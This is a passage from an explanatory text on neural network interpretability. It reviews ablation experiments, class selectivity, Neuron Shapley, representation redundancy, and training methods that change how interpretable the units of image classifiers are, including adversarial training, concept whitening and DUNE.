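GoogLeNet has the highest average MIS of all 835 networks. But according to Cammarata, the researchers who first studied it could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer, so a retrained version with interpretable units attracted attention. A single ranking of networks cannot reflect both findings.

The simplest explanation is that the last layer has little effect on the average. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layers of every network, but did not specify whether "last" meant only the classifier or also the final convolutional block. If they left out the whole block, the high score does not cover the units Cammarata describes.

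If GoogLeNet's average of 0.908 includes the final block, the units in that block must have scored well above chance. The block has 1,024 of the network's roughly 7,000 units. If they had all scored at chance, 0.5, the other units would have needed to average about 0.98, which is higher than the 0.95 or so that even the clearest units reach in a typical network.

A unit can score well on the forced-choice test without being readable in Cammarata's sense. Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars, and its nine example photographs show five cats and four cars. If the new photographs show a cat and a loaf of bread, a participant will correctly choose the cat without knowing why the unit responds to both cats and cars. DreamSim can succeed in the same way, by matching the new cat to the five in the examples. Reading a unit requires finding a rule that covers all the examples, but the test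 measures only whether people can recognise more of what they have just seen.

The 2017 ranking fits this explanation. Bau and colleagues looked only at the end of each network, where GoogLeNet matched fewer concepts than VGG-16 despite having twice as many units. GoogLeNet came first in one study and third out of four in another, perhaps because its units are clear in the middle layers and obscure at the end. Publishing its MIS separately for each layer would test this directly without new participants.

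## Does a network depend more on its interpretable units?

Researchers test whether a network uses its interpretable units by switching units off and measuring how its accuracy changes, because comparing whole networks can't show this. Early results seemed to conflict, partly because some studies measured accuracy over all classes together and others measured it for each class separately.

### Switching off a unit

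Ablation removes a unit's influence by fixing its output at the same value for every image. The researcher then tests the network without retraining it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, lists zero and the unit's average output over a set of images as the usual choices for the fixed value.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting a unit to zero did significantly less damage than fixing it at its average, so they used zero throughout. This is probably because ReLU already sets many activations to zero, so later layers often receive that value, whereas they never received a unit fixed at its average for every image during training.

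### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues compared the damage from removing each unit with the unit's class selectivity, a measure that Gale and colleagues later applied to AlexNet. Class selectivity is the difference between a unit's mean activation for its top class and its mean for all other classes, divided by the sum of those two means. For a convolutional unit, they first averaged each activation map into a single number. A unit with a mean of 6 for buses and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

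The index is an imperfect measure of interpretability. Suppose 400 of 1,000 classes are animals, and a unit has a mean activation of 5 for each of them and 0 for the rest. The unit is easy to recognize as an animal detector, but its mean activation for the classes other than its top one is about 2, so it scores only (5 − 2) / (5 + 2) = 0.43, less than the bus unit. The index can also be misleadingly high. Gale and colleagues showed that some units score close to 1 but are poor detectors of their class.

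### Selective units were no more important

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small one without convolutions that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and recorded the change in test loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

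In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from removing it. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

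*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a summary for general readers, says that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. This claim goes further than the experiment, which measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels or fur. The full paper acknowledges this gap. It also suggests that selective units may harm performance, but a unit whose removal does little damage could just be redundant.

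How much a network depends on its class-selective units also varies by layer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed growing numbers of units from ResNet-50, either at random or starting with the most selective. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle parts of the network, but removing the selective units did more in the last part, probably because the classifier takes its input directly from there. Selective units in some of the earlier parts also mattered more during the first few epochs of training than later.

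### Networks that memorise are easier to damage

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether networks that recognise new images well depend less on single units. They shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could get those images right only by memorising them. When they removed more and more units in random order, networks trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy on the training images faster than networks trained without them.

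The same difference appeared without shuffling. Among 200 networks of one design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal correlated with test accuracy at 0.914. The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to destroy something the network depends on.

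A good network therefore seems to depend less on any one unit, but that doesn't make its units harder to interpret. If a network has ten clear tree detectors, it can lose one with little effect.

### How an average hides the damage

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit removals and measured the effect on each class separately. One conv5 unit in a scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms.

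An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network distinguishes 200 classes, each with the same number of test images. The table compares removing a unit that detects beds with removing one that contributes a little to every class.

| Unit removed | Classes | Change in each class, in points | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed unit | 4 | −30 | −120 |
| | 80 | +1 | +80 |
| | 116 | 0 | 0 |
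| General unit | 200 | −0.2 | −40 |

The changes for the bed unit also add up to −40, so removing either unit lowers overall accuracy by 40 / 200 = 0.2 points. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether four classes depend heavily on a unit or no class does.

Removing any one unit from the three plotted layers of AlexNet lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. But more than half of the conv5 units caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class when removed, and removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023) reports an 84% drop for "guacamole" after removing one unit that responds to mashed avocado.

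Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the effect somewhat, because one class out of hundreds will usually do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues had only 50 test images for each ImageNet class, so a single extra mistake lowers a class's accuracy by two percentage points. As a control, they rotated the layer, removed one random mixture of units, and rotated back. This hurt the worst-hit classes less than removing a single unit did, so chance alone doesn't explain the damage.

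Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. However, it did more damage to the worst-hit class. Removing units with a higher IoU for a Network Dissection concept also did more damage to that class, though this relationship was weaker. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, describes the link between selectivity and damage to the worst-hit class as relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

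A unit's concept scores also help predict which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the IoU scores of units from three AlexNets and tested it on units from two others. It identified the most affected class out of 365 for 38.7% of units. The labels therefore carry some information about how the network uses a unit, as well as what activates it.

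### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images, then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images.

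Single-class accuracy measures how well the network distinguishes one class from all others, weighted so that guessing gives 50%. The four most important units for the class "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against everything else | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
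| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, the network could hardly recognise them, while its overall accuracy fell by less than a point. With only those 20 units, it recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before but lost almost all its ability to recognise other classes. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on the two-way test to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of only 3.6%.

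Bau and colleagues then listed the four most important units for each of the 365 classes and counted how many lists each of the 512 units was on. The average was about three. Units on more lists had a higher IoU with their concept, while units on one list or none were less interpretable. This helps explain why class selectivity was a poor guide. A tree detector is easy to name, but it is not selective for any one class because it can help the network recognize ski resorts, parks and forests.

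This is the best evidence that a network depends more on its interpretable units, but it comes from one layer of one network. Part of the relationship may also reflect how common and how large the detected objects are. Trees, for example, appear in many kinds of scene, so a tree detector is widely useful, and they often cover large areas, so a high IoU is easier to reach.

The result also seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that removing units with a higher IoU did less damage to overall accuracy. Both could be true even of the same network. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 5 points on each of 20 classes, that unit may appear on 20 lists, but the average over 365 classes falls by only 0.27 points. Removing a unit that may appear on no list does more damage overall if it lowers accuracy by half a point on every class.

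In the classifier, Bau and colleagues chose units by their importance and then looked at their labels. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they chose units by label instead, and switched off the 20 that best matched "tree". The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. This meets Freiesleben's second condition for saying that units represent a concept, which is that removing the units changes how the network handles the concept. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

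A unit's importance is still distinct from its activity. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each unit in ResNet-50 raises or lowers the score of the network's chosen class. A very active unit can lower that score, so a label based only on what excites a unit can't show whether it raises or lowers a class's score. Ablation was more effective when groups of units were chosen by these contributions than when they were chosen by activation. For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of a layer's units greatly reduced accuracy but left other classes largely unaffected.

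### When several units carry the same information

Ablation can miss an important unit if other units carry the same information. Suppose units A and B both detect snow, and the next layer needs only one of them to be active. If the network recognises 80% of ski resorts with both units, it still recognises 80% after either one is removed, but only 50% after both are removed.

| Units left | Ski resorts recognised |
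|---|---|
| A and B | 80% |
| A only | 80% |
| B only | 80% |
| Neither | 50% |

Removing either unit alone doesn't change the score, so both look useless when units are ablated one at a time. Removing both lowers the score by 30 points. A small drop after removing one unit therefore shows that the network can perform well without that unit, but not that it makes no use of what the unit detects.

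One remedy is to credit each unit with its average effect over many combinations. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, imagine adding the units to the network one by one and define the importance of unit i as

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

where S is the set of units added before i, and V is the accuracy of the network with only the units in brackets switched on. In the example, A adds 30 points if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its importance is 15. So is B's, and together they account for the full 30 points.

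A real network has too many orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values from a sample. They applied this method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, replacing each removed filter's output with its average. Removing the 10 most important filters lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

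Ghorbani and Zou could describe what some of the critical filters respond to, such as vertical stripes or crowded scenes. They judged this by eye and did not compare these filters with less important ones, so the result doesn't show that critical filters are unusually interpretable.

Redundancy is especially clear at the end of a network. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on a random fifth of the 2,048 values that ResNet-50 passes to its classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on all 2,048. The number of units needed varies widely by task, as the table shows.

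| Task | Share of units needed, ResNet-50 | Share needed, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10% | 5% |
| Pets (37 classes) | 10% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 50% | 20% |
| Flowers (102 classes) | 80% | 20% |

These are the shares of randomly chosen units that gave at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy. The redundancy decreased when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with a narrower final layer. When accuracy fell, most of the loss was in a few classes, as in the single-unit removals.

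These results don't contradict the ski resort experiment. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most damaging units and left the later layers unchanged, while Nanda and colleagues removed units at random and trained a new classifier, which could learn to use whatever copies remained.

The random fifth of units also doesn't show that a network could do without its interpretable units altogether, because it would contain about a fifth of them, probably including detectors for many of the common concepts. A better test would be to train one classifier on only the interpretable units and another on the same number of uninterpretable ones.

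Researchers can also remove a feature from every unit that carries it by deleting its direction from the layer. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) compared this with ablating a single unit in a language model. The unit distinguishes grammatical words such as "the" from words with more content. Ablating it hardly changed the model's predictions, but deleting the feature's direction did 148 times as much damage as deleting a random direction. The unit reliably indicated a feature that the model used, but the model didn't need the unit itself.

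### Do large weights mark the important units?

If interpretability is an uncertain guide to importance, weight size might be a better one. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger total weights did more damage, both to overall accuracy and to the worst-hit class. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much finer scale in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, and one filter may have thousands of weights.

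They ranked the weights of three convolutional networks by size, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated. They also removed weights in groups and retrained the rest. The networks did not recover from losing the largest tenth of their weights, but in the two ResNets nearly all the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

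Chen and colleagues caution that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy so little that the ranking of weights by importance is noisy, and that removing a tenth of the weights also reduces what the network can learn. Their results are evidence against treating every large weight as important, but they provide little evidence about interpretable units, because a unit's function depends on all its weights together.

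All of these experiments remove units from a network that has already learned to use them. A network that loses its bed detector after training may fail on bedrooms, but if it had never developed one, it might have learned to recognise bedrooms in another way. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablation can show whether a trained network uses class-selective units, but that testing whether it needed to learn them requires changing the training.

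## What happens to accuracy when training makes units more or less interpretable?

The evidence is mixed on whether training should encourage interpretable units, and *Unboxing the Black Box* calls the question unsettled. It cites one study in which performance improved when units became less monosemantic, meaning less specific to a single thing, and another in which more capable models had more monosemantic units. Some researchers have changed a network's design, task or training images and then counted the interpretable units. Others have acted on the units directly by adding a term to the training objective.

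### Batch normalisation, dropout and width

Bau and colleagues trained several variants of a scene-recognition AlexNet and used Network Dissection to count the detectors in conv5. Zhou and colleagues later added a variant that was wider in almost every layer.

| Variant | Change in top-1 accuracy, in points | Change in detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation in every convolutional layer | +0.5 (50.0% to 50.5%) | far fewer |
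| No dropout | −0.8 (50.0% to 49.2%) | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| conv5 widened from 256 to 768 units | about −0.5 | many more |
| All convolutional layers but the first widened threefold | about +0.5 | more in every convolutional layer |

The clearest result comes from batch normalisation. With it, the network lost many of its detectors, yet its accuracy rose by half a point. That is a small gain from a single network, but if the representation had depended on those detectors, it should have become clearly worse.

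Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which lets the network rotate its axes freely during training. This explanation is doubtful because batch normalisation only rescales each unit separately, whereas full whitening also removes correlations between units. The effect may not extend to other designs, since ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation throughout and had more unique detectors than any other network in the 2017 comparison.

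Accuracy and the number of object detectors both fell when the network was trained without dropout. But dropout is a standard way to stop a network from memorising its training images, so removing it could have lowered accuracy regardless of its effect on the detectors.

In the experiments on width, Bau and colleagues also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, averaged each conv5 activation map into one number, and computed the class scores directly from those averages. The direct connection to the classes might itself encourage nameable units, and the missing layers might explain the half-point loss. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it recognise scenes.

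When Zhou and colleagues widened the earlier layers as well, accuracy and the number of detectors both rose. The last layer of Cammarata's retrained GoogLeNet became readable after design changes meant to help deep layers learn, and Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in the more accurate ResNet-50. None of the training objectives rewarded units for matching concepts, so in these cases readable units may be a by-product of better learning. Better learning doesn't always make units more readable, however, since batch normalisation also helps networks learn but made AlexNet's units less readable.

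### Changing the task

Training on scenes gave more unique detectors than training on objects. Self-supervised training, which needs no human labels, gave many texture detectors but few object detectors. The detectors tend to suit the training task. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as input. One that learned to predict the sound that goes with a video frame had some detectors for people and cars, both of which make noise. Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to help write captions for photographs, and many object detectors emerged, so class labels are not the only kind of human description that encourages them.

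Units can also change their function when the task changes. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept the same label and 117 changed. A unit for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. For 96 of the 117, the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour. The network ended up almost as accurate as one trained on scenes from the start.

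Accuracy on scenes isn't directly comparable with accuracy on objects or colouring, so these experiments are better evidence of where detectors come from than of whether they improve accuracy.

### Training on altered images

Adversarial training keeps the task and the design but changes the images. Its purpose is to protect a network against adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to notice that make the network give a wrong answer. During training, a search alters each image x by a small amount Δ to make the loss L as high as possible, and the network learns from the altered image:

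minimise over the weights: average of [ max over Δ of L(x + Δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three designs with and without this training.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images, standard training | Accuracy on ordinary images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.8% |
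| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 57.9% |

On adversarial images, the standard networks were right less than 1% of the time, while the robust ones scored 22% to 36%.

The robust networks' units had simpler functions. Under Network Dissection, the robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors. Its units also responded to a narrower range of things. For example, the images that most activated a conv5 unit labelled "striped" in the standard network included dog faces, while those for a unit with the same label in the robust network consistently showed grids and zebras.

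Whether these units are more interpretable depends on the measure. A unit that responds only to stripes is probably easier for a person to predict, but the robust network scores lower on a count of object detectors.

The effect on representation quality is also mixed. The robust networks lost 17 to 26 percentage points on ImageNet, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such networks transferred better to other tasks. They suggest this may be because the units detect simple features useful for many purposes. The training changed the images, filters and units together, so neither the loss nor the gain can be attributed to the units alone.

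### Pushing class selectivity up and down

Leavitt and Morcos acted on the units directly in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They averaged the class selectivity index, which runs from 0 to 1, over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, and added the result S to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α · S

Training minimises the loss, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. When α is zero, the network trains as usual.

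Their main experiments used ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained 20 networks for each setting, so small differences are much more reliable than those in the AlexNet variants.

| α | Average class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | higher than normal | about 25% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1.0 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3.0 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |

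Reducing selectivity by about a third raised accuracy by two percentage points, and the network could lose two thirds of its selectivity without becoming less accurate than normal. Once average selectivity dropped below about 0.10, accuracy fell more and more. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested.

On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. ResNet-20's selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only two points. A network similar to VGG-16 lost half a point when its selectivity fell to a fifth of the normal level. Increasing selectivity again lowered accuracy in both networks.

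A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity over mixtures of units, as a rotation does. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation that made each layer as selective as possible. Even after the best rotation, networks trained with stronger penalties were less selective on average, so the penalty did more than spread selectivity over mixtures of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, selectivity after the best rotation was about the same whatever the penalty, perhaps because layers so close to the output have to separate the classes in some form.

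### Class selectivity is not interpretability

A unit can be easy to name without being selective for one class, like the animal detector in the previous section. A wheel detector that responds equally to cars and trucks also has an index below 1. To reach 1, it would have to respond to the wheels of cars but not to those of trucks. That would make it no easier to understand, and later layers could no longer use it to recognise both vehicles. With hundreds of classes, more of them share parts and textures, so rewarding selectivity may discourage detectors that are useful for many classes. This could explain why accuracy fell so sharply.

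A unit with an index near zero can still be interpretable, such as a detector for vertical edges. The experiment therefore shows that networks don't need units devoted to single classes, but it doesn't show that they could do without units for wheels, fur or stripes. Running Network Dissection or the forced-choice test on the same networks would show how many interpretable units remained.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Normally, selectivity in these layers rises sharply in the first epoch and falls over the next few. When they suppressed it from the start, the network learned significantly less well. When they waited until the fifth epoch to suppress it, accuracy was about normal.

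Selective units may therefore help a network early in training even if the finished network hardly needs them. The network is close to linear then, so Ranadive and colleagues speculate that such units provide a crude shortcut for recognising classes. They don't know how this shortcut helps later training. The result also limits what can be concluded from ResNet-18, where a penalty applied throughout training improved accuracy.

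### Filters that each detect one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, aimed for units that detect a single part of an animal, such as a cat's head, without anyone having to outline the parts. Their method works on the filters in the last convolutional layers:

1. Assign each filter to the category whose images excite it most.
2. For each image, find the position where the filter's activation map is highest.
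3. Apply a template that keeps activations close to that position and removes those further away.
4. Add a term to the training objective that rewards a map with one compact peak on images of the filter's own category, and no activity on images of other categories.

With their settings, the template keeps only activations less than a quarter of the map's width from the peak, counting horizontal plus vertical distance.

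The experiments compared ordinary and modified versions of several networks on six kinds of animal. The one-animal task was to tell one kind of animal from everything else, and the six-animal task was to choose among all six. The part score is the average share of images in which a filter's active area overlaps its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2.

| Network and task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, modified | Part score, ordinary | Part score, modified |
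|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M, one animal | 96.8% | 94.2% | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| VGG-S, one animal | 97.7% | 95.5% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16, one animal | 98.7% | 95.4% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| VGG-M, six animals | 81.9% | 88.0% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| VGG-S, six animals | 78.2% | 86.1% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, six animals | 89.7% | 91.6% | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The modified networks were two to three points less accurate on the one-animal task but two to eight points more accurate on the six-animal task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear functions early in training makes the rest of the learning easier.

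The modified networks had an additional convolutional layer, which may also have helped, and the paper doesn't describe adding one to the ordinary networks. Some of the rise in the part score also comes directly from the template, which removes activity far from the peak before the score is computed.

The six-animal result seems to conflict with the harm that Leavitt and Morcos found, since this method also ties each filter to one category, but six categories are a much easier case. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, or about 85 per animal. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would have fewer filters than classes, and a filter for wheels or fur would have to serve only one class. Zhang and colleagues leave filters for parts shared by several categories to future work. They also leave out ResNets, whose shortcut connections mix the patterns of different filters.

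### Assigning concepts to units

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, let the researcher choose what certain units should stand for. Their method replaces one batch normalisation step with

r = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

where z is the list of the layer's values at one position and μ is their mean. The matrix W whitens the values, so that each has the same spread and no two are correlated. Q is a rotation. Rotating whitened values leaves them whitened, so the method is free to choose the rotation that puts named concepts on particular axes.

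The method determines Q from a separate set of example pictures for each concept, such as cropped photographs of aeroplanes. Most training steps keep Q fixed and improve classification. Every 20 batches, a different step adjusts Q so that the aeroplane pictures score as high as possible on the first axis, the bed pictures on the second, and so on.

The method was tested by inserting it into networks already trained on 365 kinds of scene and training them for one more epoch. Each result is an average over five runs, each using three randomly chosen concepts.

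| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Accuracy changed by less than one point in every case, though the extra epoch may have offset a small loss. The chosen axes generally separated their concepts from others better than the best single unit in an ordinary network did. The networks also used these axes, as shuffling the values on the "airplane" axis between images made airfields harder to recognise but hardly affected recognition of bedrooms.

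This is good evidence that a network can have a few units with chosen meanings with almost no loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about making a whole layer readable, because ResNet-18 has between 64 and 512 units in each convolutional layer, and most of the axes had no assigned concept.

An assigned name can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to the second layer, the images that scored highest for "airplane" showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The layer was too early in the network to detect aeroplanes, so the axis represented the nearest simple pattern. Whitening may also be too strict for concepts that naturally occur together, such as aeroplanes and sky, because it requires their axes to be uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing correlations within groups of related concepts.

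### Methods from 2026

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tests a term in the training objective that places units with related functions close together. The term lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points at the setting reported. Units that work together formed clusters, but individual units did not become more specific to single classes, so organising a layer does not necessarily make its units easier to interpret.

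Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, trained networks with a forward-forward method, in which each layer learns from its own objective, without an error signal passed back from the output. They sent each class through its own part of the network and reported units that each respond to one concept, with more abstract concepts in deeper layers. Networks trained this way from scratch were the most accurate among those using forward-forward methods, but that comparison doesn't show how their accuracy compares with that of ordinarily trained networks. Some of the units' selectivity also comes from the design itself, because each class has a separate route through the network.

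Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoided the loss of accuracy by leaving training unchanged. Their method splits a unit that responds to several things into subunits that add up to the original. It finds which units in the previous layer contributed to the unit's activation at each of the image locations where it is most active. It then groups activations with similar contributors and creates a subunit for each group.

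Suppose a unit responds to dogs and violins because it computes 2 × fur + 3 × strings + 1 × contrast. The method could split it into

A = 2 × fur + 0.5 × contrast

B = 3 × strings + 0.5 × contrast

For a photograph that scores 4 for fur, 0 for strings and 2 for contrast, A is 9 and B is 1, which add up to the original unit's value of 10. This holds for every image, so the network's predictions can't change. In tests on several models, including DINOv2, the subunits were at least as readable as those from the best existing methods.

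A random rotation makes a network's units harder to interpret and this method makes them easier to interpret, but neither changes the network's predictions. The number of interpretable units can therefore rise or fall while accuracy stays exactly the same. However, Bağcı and colleagues form the groups from only the strongest activations, so a subunit may still respond to a mixture of things when it is less active.
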